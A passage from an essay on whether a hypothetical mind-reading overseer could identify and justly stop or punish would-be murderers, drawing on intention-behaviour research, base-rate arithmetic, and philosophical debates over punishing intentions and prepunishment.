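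Correlations don't show how much behaviour changes when an intention changes. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) estimates this effect from 47 experimental tests of treatments that strengthened people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention produced a small-to-medium change in behaviour, of 0.36 standard deviations.

Most of the gap between intentions and acts comes from people who intend to act and then don't. Sheeran's review covered exercise, condom use and cancer screening. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) reports that, at the median, 47 per cent of those who intended to act failed to, while only 7 per cent of those with no such intention acted anyway. If planned murder followed the same pattern, nearly half of the people flagged by an overseer that read every intention perfectly would not have acted.

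No researcher can recruit people who intend to kill and wait to see what happens, so it is hard to know whether murder follows that pattern. Exercise is tiresome and easy to put off, so a man consumed by hatred may be more likely to do what he intends than someone who means to go jogging. Sheeran and Webb's review partly supports this. People are more likely to carry out an intention that comes from their own attitudes than one that comes from social pressure, and more likely still if they have strong feelings about the act. But people also carry out easy intentions more often than difficult ones, and a sense of moral obligation helps them do what they planned, whereas a poisoner's conscience, if he has one, works against his plan.

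The questionnaires may also exaggerate the gap between intention and action. Someone who ticks a box saying he intends to exercise may only wish to, without the settled commitment Bratman describes. An overseer that could tell a wish from a commitment would discard many of the reported intentions that are never carried out.

The best indicator that someone will act on an intention is its stability, which researchers measure by asking the same person about it on separate occasions. In one study, stability still made a difference when six years separated the intention from the behaviour. Experience of an activity tends to stabilise people's intentions about it, at least until the activity becomes a habit, but a man planning his first murder has no such experience. An overseer that found the same resolve in him every day for a month would have much better evidence than one that read his mind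 once, but it would have to wait out the month without intervening.

Sheeran and Webb also describe how intentions fail. In one experiment, 8 per cent of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of just five seconds, and 24 per cent did so when the researchers divided their attention. People also neglect to prepare, miss the occasion, or have second thoughts at the moment of acting, sometimes because they did not anticipate how they would feel. On Thursday the poisoner might feel a revulsion he has never felt before, which even a perfect reading on Monday could not have included.

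### How many people think about killing

An overseer that mistook fantasies for intentions would do far worse. In 1993 Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked university students to describe the last time they had thought about killing someone and what had set it off. At least one such fantasy was reported by 68 per cent of the students, and by 69 per cent in a follow-up study. Rates reached 79 per cent for men and 66 per cent for women, according to Iowa State University's *Offenders’ deadly thoughts may hold answer to reducing crime*. The most common trigger was feeling personally threatened.

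UT Austin's *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (2005) reports that the evolutionary psychologist David Buss later led a study of 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers. According to a passage from The American Scholar, reprinted in the Dayton Daily News, he found that 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women had had at least one vivid homicidal fantasy. Duntley and Buss (2011), in *Homicide Adaptations*, propose that humans evolved several psychological mechanisms for killing, each sensitive to particular circumstances. If they are right, a disposition to kill in some situation may be so widespread that it would hardly help an overseer pick out likely killers. The survey results, however, do not depend on this explanation of why people kill.

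The proportions fall when researchers ask about a shorter period or a more definite act. In a study that followed teenagers towards adulthood, 14 per cent of men and 5.5 per cent of women at age 20 had thought in the past month about killing someone they knew, according to the University of Cambridge. *Prevalence of thoughts of shooting others among US adults* (Hicks and Ilgen, 2026) found, from a national survey of about 7,000 people, that 7.3 per cent had at some time thought about shooting someone and 3.3 per cent, or about 8.7 million adults, had thought about it in the past year.

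Few of these people can have killed anyone. Gizmodo's *Here’s How Many Americans Have Ever Thought About Shooting Someone Else* puts American gun deaths in 2024 at about 44,000, and suicides account for over half of such deaths, which leaves fewer than 22,000. Even if a different one of the 8.7 million had caused each of those deaths, only about one in 400 would have killed someone. The same number of killers among all adults would be about one in 12,000. So even if having the thought made someone thirty times more likely to kill, an overseer that flagged everyone who had it would be wrong about 399 times out of 400.

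Conduct predicts acts better than thought does, but it still produces many false positives. The University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people* reports that about 8 per cent of those who had ever thought of shooting someone, or well over a million Americans, had taken a gun to a particular place where they might do it. Buss's work on men who kill partners after a separation shows a similar problem. UT Austin reports that 88 per cent of the women killed in this way had been stalked first, but most stalkers do not kill. An overseer that mistook the 88 per cent for the share of stalkers who kill would wrongly treat stalking as a nearly certain sign of a future killing.

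The criminologist Matt DeLisi and his colleagues found that offenders with homicidal thoughts were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes. DeLisi says that for most people such thoughts are brief and arise from a dispute. He sees a problem when someone starts to work out when killing would be appropriate, consider the consequences or simulate the act, according to Iowa State University. On this view, the overseer would be right to think the man who rehearses the dose every night is more dangerous than a driver who curses someone at a junction, even though the man still hasn't decided anything.

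### What machines can predict and decode

So far, machines have been better at predicting what people generally do than what a given person will do. An early example is the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020, in which Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams thousands of details about some 4,000 American families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and eviction. Their best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation in two of the six outcomes and about 5 per cent in the others. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

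In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. However, these were laboratory tasks with few options and low stakes.

Another group, led by Tianyi Peng, tested "digital twins" the same year. They gave a language model a person's answers to hundreds of questions and had it answer new ones as that person would. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged about 0.2. That is weaker than the correlation between people's intentions and their actions, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

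Decoding of mental content has advanced faster. Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes implanted in the brain. A computer turned sentences they silently imagined into text, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The participants had agreed to the implants and helped to train the decoder. It also decoded inner speech, which is not the same as intention, since someone who thinks the words "I'll kill him" might be making a decision, joking or recalling a line from a film.

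None of these systems is a good guide to the limits of a superintelligence, and none is nearly accurate enough to find a future murderer in a large population.

### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million would kill someone this year if left alone. The base rate, the share of the population that would do the harm, is then one in 100,000. Suppose also that the overseer flags 99 per cent of the future killers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

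| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would kill | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Would not kill | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The detector wrongly flags only about one innocent person in a thousand, but there are so many innocent people that the false flags far outnumber the 99 real cases.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of future killers whom the overseer flags and *f* the share of other people whom it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

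*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

For nine in ten flags to be right, there can be only 11 false flags alongside the 99 true ones. That is about one in 900,000 of the 9,999,900 people who would not kill, so the false-positive rate would have to be roughly 900 times lower than before. Flagging the one remaining killer would make almost no difference to the proportion of flags that are right.

The overseer could try to reach this standard by checking everyone twice. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 98 true flags and 10 false ones would remain, so nine in ten would be correct. But the two tests' mistakes would probably be related. A test of an innocent man's diary might wrongly flag him because he has an elaborate revenge fantasy, and a brain scan might then flag him for the same reason. If half of the innocent people flagged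 the first time were like him, 5,000 false flags would remain after the second test.

People also change their minds, so even an overseer that never misread an intention would flag some who were going to give up their plans. To flag fewer of them, it would have to predict which ones would give up, or wait until some had.

### Checking a flag after the man is stopped

These calculations assume that somebody knows the error rates. Suppose the police take away the man's poison on Wednesday because of a flag, and on Friday the partner is alive. The partner would also be alive if the man had been about to abandon the plan, or had never had one. Once the police have stopped the man, they can't tell from the outcome whether the flag was a true positive or a false positive.

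An overseer whose flags were all correct could therefore leave the same record as one whose flags were nearly all wrong, because in both cases the police would have stopped people who then killed no one. A fall in the murder rate would prove only that the flags included some people who would have killed, and locking up a tenth of the population at random would lower the rate too. Murders by people the overseer never flagged would still be visible, but counting them would show only how many murderers it misses and not how many innocent people it flags.

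The US Supreme Court accidentally created such a test in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), when it ruled that New York had unlawfully kept a man in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The state then moved 967 similarly held patients, whom its psychiatrists had considered dangerous, to ordinary hospitals. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them and found that only about a fifth assaulted anybody over the next four years. Without the ruling, the psychiatrists could have kept believing their forecasts indefinitely.

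The overseer's designers could test it better in advance by giving it old records up to a certain date and comparing its flags with what people later did, which the flags could not have affected. This would need few resources and would harm no one. But old records would lack the brain data or constant recordings that an overseer might depend on, and people may behave differently once they know that it exists.

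A stronger test would rely on the overseer being fast enough to stop an attempt after it begins. The overseer would give an independent auditor a sealed record of each flag and intervene only if the person began an attempt. The auditor could later compare the flags with the attempts. A small random sample would be enough to expose a bad detector. Of 300 flagged people, about 270 would attempt a killing if nine flags in ten were right, but only about three would at the accuracy in the table. The intended victims would be depending on the interception without having agreed to it, so the designers would first need to be very sure that it worked, perhaps by running trials on less serious offences.

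Auditors could also check the overseer's readings. If it reports that the man has hidden poison behind the paint tins in his garage, they can look there. Finding the poison would be good evidence that the overseer had read his plan correctly, but it would not show that he would have carried it out.

Sealed trials work only when the overseer can safely wait, and no auditor could let someone with a plan to release a pathogen continue just to test a prediction. People would therefore have the least direct evidence about the flags they most wanted the overseer to act on early. They could test the overseer on ordinary crimes and hope that its accuracy carried over, but people who plan catastrophes are rare and may not think much like other criminals.

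### Forecasts that change what people do

A flag may also change the conduct it describes. In *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling and mainly promise power over others. Her summary of the book, *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, contrasts them with weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. A forecast about a person changes what he and others expect, and they act on those expectations. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she gives the example of telling a student that he is terrible and will fail.

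The poisoner's case could go the same way. Suppose he has resolved to kill his partner only if the partner cheats him again, and the overseer warns the partner. The partner panics, empties the joint account and moves abroad. The poisoner has now been cheated again, so he sets out to kill the partner. The overseer flagged him correctly, but he might never have harmed anyone without the warning.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves. Véliz describes how Muhammad Ali predicted that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be "no contest". The boast spurred Frazier on, and Ali lost. If an officer tells the poisoner that the overseer knows about his plan for Thursday, he may well abandon it, and the forecast will have been useful because it did not come true.

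A public forecast can still be accurate even if it changes what the man does. Let *f* be the probability of killing that the overseer announces, and *r*(*f*) the probability that the man kills after hearing it. The forecast is accurate if *r*(*f*) = *f*. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954, for election forecasts, that an accurate forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. If the man's chance of killing is 50 per cent when the overseer announces zero, and falls by 0.4 percentage points for each point announced, the accurate forecast is about 36 per cent. An accurate yes-or-no forecast isn't always possible, because the man might do the opposite of whatever the overseer announces.

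More than one forecast can also be accurate, because announcing a forecast can change what the man does. If the overseer tells him he has a 5 per cent chance of killing, he may ignore it, and 5 per cent may be correct. If it announces 60 per cent, he may lose his job, his friends and his reasons for restraint, and 60 per cent may then be correct. An overseer rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the harmless forecast.

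This supports part of Véliz's case, since a forecast can be accurate because it helped to cause the result. It is harder to accept her more general claim that when people become better at predicting human behaviour, they are determining what others will do, not discovering it. Her extreme example is that it is easy to predict where someone will be tomorrow if you put him in jail. But people also predict their friends quite well without controlling them. The claim could be tested on an overseer by comparing the flags it announces with flags that are sealed so that nobody sees them. If the sealed flags were as accurate, control would not explain the accuracy.

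Véliz also maintains that predictions are never facts, because facts belong to the present and the past. Martin Cohen disputes this in his review of the book, The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). He objects that surely two and two will make four tomorrow, and the sun will rise in the east barring some upheaval in the solar system. He thinks the world is much closer to the mechanical universe of physics and social science than her account allows. His examples don't fit human conduct very well, since arithmetic doesn't depend on time and the sun doesn't make decisions. But an overseer doesn't need facts about the future. If it gives each of 100 people a 30 per cent chance of killing someone, and 30 of them go on to do so, its forecasts are informative whether or not it was already a fact that any one of them would.

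In the podcast, she says that people cannot argue against a decision based on a prediction, because predictions are neither verifiable nor falsifiable. This is too strong as a general claim. "He will pour poison on Thursday" has been proved false by Friday if everyone left him alone and he stayed at home. The prediction becomes untestable if someone acts on it, and then the man has a real grievance, because he cannot prove that he would have stayed at home. He is better placed to dispute a reading of his current intentions. Even on her view, an intention he has today is a present fact, and he can produce evidence about it, such as the letter in which he had already forgiven his partner.

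Véliz wants people to heed warnings of murder. In Nigel Warburton's interview with her, *The best books on Prophecy*, she praises Hannah Arendt's point that it makes no sense to argue with a potential murderer over whether his victim should live, and that the right response is to rescue the victim. An overseer could follow this advice by getting the partner out of the bar, which requires much less certainty about the man than locking him up would.

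### Errors that greater intelligence could remove

Many of the overseer's possible mistakes come from missing or misunderstood evidence, and a more capable system would make fewer of them. It could tell a nightly fantasy from a plan, see that a resolution had lapsed, or combine police and medical records that no official had read together. It would also be better at judging how confident to be. But if it flagged everyone it correctly estimated to have a 30 per cent chance of killing, 70 per cent of the flags would still be false positives.

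Errors about choices the man has not yet made are harder to remove. Philosophers disagree about whether his present state and his surroundings already settle what he will choose. If they do, a perfect forecast is possible in principle, but the overseer would need to know much more than his state of mind. Whether he pours the poison may depend on whether the partner apologises, an old friend telephones or a late train keeps him or the partner away from the bar. Each of these events has its own causes, including the choices of people who have never heard of him. If nothing yet settles his choice, the best possible forecast on Monday might be a 60 per cent chance that he pours the poison, and a more intelligent overseer would give the same figure.

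In either case, the forecast would normally improve as Thursday approached, because he would already have made some of the choices that the overseer had to guess at on Monday.

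## Whether anyone is guilty before acting

Suppose the overseer is certain on Wednesday that the man has decided to poison his partner and that he will pour the poison on Thursday. Someone could call him guilty already, on the grounds that he is culpable for his decision or that he deserves punishment now for the poisoning he will commit.

These reasons do not always apply to the same people, since one man may plan a murder and then decide against it, and another may one day kill without having planned it.

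### Whether deciding to kill is itself a wrong

One old defence of the rule against punishing thoughts is that life without it would be intolerable. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen wrote that if the law punished every improper thought, all mankind would be criminals. Mendlow answers that life would be just as intolerable if the law punished every improper act, including every unkindness and petty betrayal. Legal systems avoid this by punishing only grave acts, and they could likewise punish only grave thoughts. His main candidate is a firm intention to kill, particularly one formed after long reflection.

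He argues first that such an intention is dangerous. People who feel invested in a decision are less likely to reconsider it, and they tend to remember it as better justified than it was and to discount evidence against it. He concludes that a competent person who intends to kill and has the means may be at least as dangerous as someone who drives recklessly or keeps volatile explosives, both of which are crimes. This is plausible even though people in the psychological studies fail to carry out nearly half of their intentions. Even if only one in ten settled plans to murder led to a death, each plan would still be far more dangerous than a typical reckless journey.

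The intention could also wrong the partner without endangering him, for example if the poisoner were too incompetent to hurt anyone. Mendlow holds that a conclusive moral reason not to kill someone is almost always a conclusive reason not to plan or intend to kill them. He allows for bizarre exceptions. Suppose a billionaire will pay a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to commit a murder the next afternoon, whether or not he goes through with it. The man would have some reason to form the intention but no reason to kill.

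Ordinary reactions support the view that intending to kill is a wrong. If the partner found out about the plan, he would resent it, demand that the man give it up and expect an apology. If the intention were only a flaw in the man's character, the partner could think less of him but would have no standing to ask how he dared.

People accept statements as evidence of intention all the time. When a friend says she will be at lunch at noon, they believe her because she usually does what she says, even though she has not yet set out for the restaurant. Mendlow concedes that intentions to commit crimes would often be hard to prove, and that a law against them would make the police rely heavily on confessions. These are good reasons not to pass the law, but they do not show that punishing a man would wrong him if everyone knew his intention. Similarly, Mendlow notes, torture produces unreliable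 information, but that is not the basic reason it is wrong. If an overseer could read intentions accurately and without abuse, most of the practical objections would disappear, and anyone who still opposed punishing the poisoner for his decision would need an objection of principle.

### Whether it matters that he can still change his mind

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that a person is not culpable for anything until he "unleashes" a risk that he does not completely control. A man who plans to poison his partner can still remove all the danger by changing his mind. Applied strictly, their view implies that he has unleashed nothing even when he is holding the poisoned glass, because he can still empty it into the sink. Once he has handed it to his partner and left the room, he no longer completely controls the risk to the partner's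 life.

Mendlow thinks this exaggerates how easily people drop their intentions. He also points out that the state may condemn people for creating some risks they still control, such as by acquiring a very deadly weapon and storing it safely, or by obtaining nuclear launch codes. In his view, Alexander and Ferzan show only that an intention is less culpable before a person acts on it than afterwards.

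His examples do not quite match the poisoner's case. A thief can steal a weapon, and launch codes can leak, so the person who has them does not fully control the risk, whereas nobody can steal an intention. His point about how intentions persist is more convincing. If Bratman is right that people seldom stop to ask whether to reconsider, the man may be able to drop his plan at any point in the week and never think of doing so. But this makes the killing more likely without taking it out of his control, and Alexander and Ferzan could reply that guilt depends on control. Ferzan has a separate theory of when the state may interfere with people who are not yet guilty, and she does not conclude that it must leave him alone.

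Duff's objection is based on moral autonomy. To respect someone as a responsible agent, he argues, is to treat him as open to persuasion. While a man is only intending or preparing to commit murder, others may appeal to his conscience or remind him of the penalty. If they punish him then, they treat him as someone who will neither be dissuaded nor change his own mind. The law should therefore leave him a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to repent.

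Duff accepts that the state may criminalise some preparation, such as when the intended crime is unusually dangerous or hard to detect, but he thinks it must never criminalise intention alone. Mendlow suggests that the difference lies in how much time the law leaves for repentance. A law against preparation gives the poisoner less time to repent, but a law against intention would leave him almost none, because he would be guilty as soon as he decided. This reasoning depends on the law offering no defence to people who give up their plans before anyone intervenes. If it did, the poisoner could still escape punishment by changing his mind on Wednesday.

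Mendlow's main objection is that Duff assumes what he needs to prove. Duff treats the man as someone who has not yet committed a punishable wrong, but the dispute is about whether the man's decision is one. In an email to Mendlow, Duff suggested that the state should wait until the man has begun a "primary wrong", as opposed to an act that is wrong only because of what it aims at. Mendlow replies that an ordinary attempt is also wrong because of what it aims at, so Duff's refinement would rule out punishing attempts too.

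Mendlow also doubts that respecting a man's autonomy means waiting for him to reconsider. Autonomous people govern themselves partly through lasting intentions, so expecting the poisoner to do what he has decided arguably respects his autonomy. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak imagines friends who have tried for years to talk a man out of a violent plan, and asks why respect for the man should protect him from punishment until he reaches for his gun. Mendlow writes that giving the man the benefit of the doubt seems naive when the evidence is unambiguous.

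Evidence about what someone will do is rarely clear, so in practice courts have good reason to follow Duff's advice. But Duff wants a limit that would hold even if nobody expected the man to change his mind. Doubt about what the man will do cannot justify that limit, because a more accurate overseer would have less doubt.

### Punishing only what the state may prevent

Mendlow concludes that an intention to kill can deserve punishment, yet he believes that the state may never punish it. His argument has two premises:

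1. The state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop people committing it simply because it is a wrong.
2. The state may not use force to disrupt people's thoughts simply because those thoughts are wrong.
3. So the state may not punish people for their thoughts.

He calls the first premise the Enforceability Constraint. Police officers may take stolen goods from a thief or lead a bomb-maker out of his laboratory, and they need no justification beyond the crime being committed.

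To defend the constraint, Mendlow supposes that the state would wrong someone by forcibly stopping an act merely because it is wrong, and that the stopping itself would be unjust, apart from any injury it caused. If the act is harmless and innocent, like consensual sex between adults, punishing it would plainly be unjust too. If the act is wrongful or dangerous, stopping it is probably unjust because the person has a right to do it anyway. Mendlow argues that the state would violate the same right if it let him act and then punished him, since punishment imposes terrible consequences on him for the same reason, that the act is wrong.

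The words "in principle" allow for practical obstacles. Suppose a man is making methamphetamine in a treehouse, and the police can stop him only by cutting down the tree, which would paralyse him. They must not cut it down, but they may still arrest him later, and a court may punish him. Cutting down the tree would violate his right not to be paralysed, but he has no right to make drugs.

The second premise rests on a right to mental integrity, which is a right not to have one's mind forcibly altered by others. Mendlow imagines a device, much like the God Machine, that detects malevolent intentions very reliably and removes them without doing other damage. He thinks the state would still wrong people by using it on them merely because they had bad intentions. The police may question the poisoner, plead with him, follow him and stand ready to stop him, because none of this changes his mind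 by force.

American courts seem to recognise a right of this kind. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against possessing obscene material in private, reasoning that the government may not control people's minds. Georgia had not drugged or hypnotised anyone, so the Court was objecting to indirect control through punishment. Mendlow only begins to explain why the mind should have more protection than the body. He suggests that people's thoughts determine who they are far more than their actions do.

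The right to mental integrity is not absolute. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed prisons to medicate a seriously mentally ill inmate against his will if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow also thinks the police may throw a stun grenade at a terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb, if they would otherwise have to shoot him. The grenade disrupts his intention, but the police throw it to save lives, not because the intention is a wrong.

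For the same reason, he sees no barrier in principle to preventive detention based on thoughts alone. The state would have to show that detention was necessary to protect the public and that nothing less intrusive would work, and he doubts it ever could. The American states that detain "sexually violent predators" after their prison terms require proof of earlier violence.

This gives the poisoner less protection from an overseer than a ban on punishing thought might suggest. No court could sentence him for his decision, but the overseer could lock him up on Wednesday if that were the only way to save his partner. A reliable overseer could show more easily than any police force that he was dangerous. But if it was fast enough to knock the glass away on Thursday, it would have more trouble showing that detention was necessary.

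The argument might seem to rule out punishing murder and attempted murder, since these also depend on what a person intended. Mendlow replies that a court punishes the whole action, not the intention as a separate part of it. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, he develops this into a general rule about what punishment should target. He argues that some existing laws may in a sense already punish thought, and that the rule would change how courts punish attempts, hate crimes and terrorism. For example, a long sentence under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 for buying a train ticket would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

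### Two challenges to this argument

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez (2019), in *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish*, accepts that punishing and preventing are linked but thinks Mendlow has the link backwards. He argues that a power to control implies a power to punish, because the state may not forcibly stop an activity it has no authority to penalise, but that it does not follow that the state may control whatever it may punish. If the state could, every legitimate criminal law would give it a power to directly stop the activity the law prohibits, which he calls "a vast and startling development".

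Brennan-Marquez's counterexample to the Enforceability Constraint is the offence of being under the influence of drugs. He claims that the state may punish people for this but may never forcibly disrupt it on the ground that it is a crime. Mendlow (2020), in *May the State Punish What It May Not Prevent?*, calls the counterexample dubious. Mendlow also denies that the constraint encourages police violence, and complains that Brennan-Marquez does not address his moral argument for it.

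The example is difficult because the police could end the offence only by sobering the person up, perhaps with an injection. Someone who accepts the constraint could treat the injection as unreasonable force, like cutting down the tree. But if even a painless, harmless injection would be wrong because it alters the person's mind, the constraint would imply that the offence should not exist. Few legislators have thought so, though that does not prove the constraint false.

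Brennan-Marquez's worry about expanding state power is more serious with an overseer than with the police. Police miss most minor offences, so their authority to stop every crime is largely theoretical. An overseer with machines everywhere could use the same authority every time somebody drove too fast on an empty road. The constraint does not require this, because it only limits what the state may punish. But it does imply that the state may in principle stop any minor offence by force, so an objection to stopping every one would need another basis, such as Rich's arguments against perfect prevention.

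The other challenge is to explain why the law should protect intentions in particular. Unlike a belief, an intention can aim at a crime and contribute nothing to the exchange of ideas. In *Think Again*, Jordan Wallace-Wolf (2021) replies that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking. He holds that thinking consists partly in believing and intending whatever one takes to be warranted, even mistakenly. Someone who could reach only lawful conclusions would therefore not be free to think about what to do.

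In his dissertation, *Mental Privacy*, Wallace-Wolf (2020) argues that the state may not punish an intention to commit a crime but may punish the first step towards committing it. He admits the serious drawback that the authorities cannot apprehend and punish people who are set on crimes but have not started. A poisoner could be punished once he went out to buy the poison, much earlier than under the English law of attempts. Duff opposes this kind of test because early steps are so ambiguous that courts would have to rely even more on confessions.

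An interest in thinking seems to protect a man who is still wondering whether to kill more than it protects one who has decided to. On Bratman's account, an intention settles a question so that the person can stop deliberating about it. Wallace-Wolf can answer that people think in order to reach conclusions, so a freedom to deliberate would be worth little if it ended when they made up their minds. This answer explains why someone should be free to reach a bad decision, but it less clearly gives him an interest in keeping that decision for months without reconsidering it.

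### Punishing a crime before it happens

The other possible ground for calling the poisoner guilty is the crime he will commit on Thursday. Prepunishment is punishing a person now for a crime that he will in fact commit later. The philosopher Christopher New defended it in 1992 with the story of Algy, a driver who is going to break the speed limit on a remote road the next morning. A law officer named Ben knows this and knows that nobody will be able to punish Algy afterwards. Algy offers to accept a fine in advance. New argues that Ben may be allowed to punish him now, and may even be required to.

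Alex Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* changes the story because criminals do not usually volunteer for punishment, and because a fine in advance could look like a fee for permission to speed. In his version, Ben has Algy arrested and sentences him to a night in prison. In the morning Algy goes free and speeds, as Ben expected. Ben is not trying to stop him, since he knows any attempt would fail.

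Saul Smilansky objected in 1994 that Ben does not respect Algy as a moral agent, because until Algy presses the accelerator he has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he could still decide not to speed and so remain innocent. New replied that Ben is not denying Algy's capacity to choose, because he has only found out how Algy is going to use it. Waiting would be an empty gesture if Ben knew that Algy would not change his mind.

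Kaiserman supports New with a further case. Suppose Algy has a time machine and could prevent an earlier speeding offence by going back and burning his car, but never will. Nobody would think it wrong to punish him for that offence just because he could still prevent it. Smilansky therefore has to explain why someone's unused ability to prevent a crime should make it wrong to punish him if the crime is in the future but not if it is in the past.

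The dispute later spread to free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, and compatibilists believe that people can still act freely and responsibly if it is true. Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argues that compatibilists have no principled way to reject prepunishment. If determinism were true and people's actions completely predictable, a compatibilist would have to say that the future criminal will act freely and be responsible, and would have no reason to wait in case he changed his mind. Since common sense rejects prepunishment, Smilansky concludes that compatibilism is much more radical than most people suppose.

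Helen Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replies that the difficulty comes from foreknowledge, not from determinism in particular. Suppose that nothing settles in advance whether Smith will commit a crime, but the police have a time machine and can travel forward, watch him do it, and return to punish him beforehand. They would have no more reason to wait than the police in Smilansky's deterministic world. Time travel may be impossible, but perfect prediction is also impossible in practice, even if determinism is true. By the same reasoning, if an overseer really knew what the poisoner was going to do, it would not matter for this debate whether that knowledge came from the laws of nature or from some other source.

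Beebee also questions whether common sense rejects prepunishment. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and section 5 forbids preparing for terrorism. She finds it more plausible that people support these laws because they prevent murders and attacks than because they punish intentions and preparations that already exist. She suggests that the intentions and preparations may just be how prosecutors learn what would otherwise happen.

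This second argument is weaker. People can support section 5 because it prevents attacks and still insist that nobody should go to prison before doing something wrong. A better test would be to imagine a man who has no interest in terrorism now but who, according to a reliable forecast, will become a bomber. If people saw preparation only as evidence, they should be equally willing to give him a life sentence, but probably few would be.

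### Kaiserman's defence against six objections

Kaiserman concludes that nothing is wrong with prepunishment, at least in principle. The most familiar objection is that it punishes the innocent. He replies that if "innocent" means only that someone has not committed the crime yet, the objection assumes that the order of events matters without explaining why. He draws on the philosopher Fred Feldman's idea that people can deserve things for what they are about to do. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve honours before he leaves. If he backs out at the last minute, many people would say that he never deserved them, so deserving them must have depended on going on the mission and not just on volunteering.

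Some theories of retribution compare how good or bad a person is over his whole life with how well his life goes, so for them the date of a punishment is irrelevant. But the soldier's case also shows a danger in rewarding or punishing people early. Unlike the soldier's medal, which the army can take back if he backs out, Algy's night in prison can't be undone.

Another complaint is that the punishment might cause the crime. In one of Kaiserman's cases, Jim locks up Rosie for a future assault, and she is so angry that she assaults him when she gets out. Kaiserman agrees that the case is absurd if Jim could predict the assault only because he already knew he would punish her. If an oracle told Jim about the assault without mentioning its cause, the outcome would be tragic but not incoherent. The complaint does not apply to Algy, since he will speed whatever Ben does.

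Deterrence is more complicated, because someone about to kill can reason that if the police were going to prepunish him, they would have done it by now. Kaiserman divides murderers into four groups and supposes that a potential murderer assigns a probability to being in each. The figures here are invented.

| Group | Could the police punish him before the murder? | Could they punish him afterwards? | Probability |
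|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | *p*₁ = 0.2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | *p*₂ = 0.1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | *p*₃ = 0.3 |
| 4 | No | No | *p*₄ = 0.4 |

If the police punish only after the crime, his chance of punishment is *p*₁ + *p*₃, or 50 per cent. If they also prepunish everyone in group 2, it is *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃, or 60 per cent. A man with his finger on the trigger can rule out group 2, because nobody has punished him yet. His chance of punishment is then (*p*₁ + *p*₃) / (*p*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₄), or about 56 per cent, which is still higher than 50.

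But the police could produce this last effect without punishing anyone early, by sending each person in group 2 a letter saying that they know what he will do and will not be able to punish him for it. Anyone who had not received a letter could then rule out being in group 2 in the same way. Kaiserman therefore concludes that prepunishment cannot be justified by its effect on people who are about to kill. It could still deter people earlier, because anyone who let a grudge grow or began to conspire would face a higher overall chance of punishment.

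The fourth objection starts from the philosopher Victor Tadros's theory that wrongdoers acquire duties to bear burdens that protect others from similar wrongs, and that punishment makes them bear those burdens. Someone who has not yet done wrong has not acquired these duties. Kaiserman agrees, but thinks that other people may impose the burdens early if they know that the duty will arise. He imagines that A is about to punch V, who can protect himself only by pulling B into the way. V knows that B, a mafia enforcer, will be ordered to punch him tomorrow and will obey. Kaiserman believes that V may use B as a shield today, even though B does not yet intend to hurt him.

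Many people will find this hard to accept, because B may not have had any hostile thoughts about V. Kaiserman also appeals to contract law, which in many jurisdictions lets one party sue as soon as it is clear that the other will break the agreement. Some judges explain this rule by saying that a person who announces that he will not perform has already broken an implied term. On their explanation, he is liable for something he has already done, so the example gives little support to punishing people for what they have not yet done.

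The fifth objection is that prepunishment cannot reform anyone, since the person will commit the crime anyway. Kaiserman imagines that Algy comes to see in prison that speeding is wrong, but knows that one day he will be late and do it again. People often regret in advance what they expect to do out of weakness, and their regret can be sincere.

The last objection is that nobody can know what a free person will do. Kaiserman replies that people can know things without ruling out every remote possibility of error. If Algy has sped on the same road every day for twenty years and considers speeding part of who he is, Ben may well know that Algy will speed tomorrow.

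The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts that such knowledge is possible but argues that a crime can justify a guilty verdict only by causing it, and a future crime cannot cause anything today. Kaiserman offers a counterexample in which a murderer tells a witness about his plan the day before the killing. The killing does not cause the witness's testimony, but a court can rely on that testimony because the same intention caused both. An accurate reading of the poisoner's intention would be connected to the crime in the same way, unlike a forecast from his age and debts, which resembles the bare statistics that courts are reluctant to convict on.

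### When prevention leaves no crime to punish

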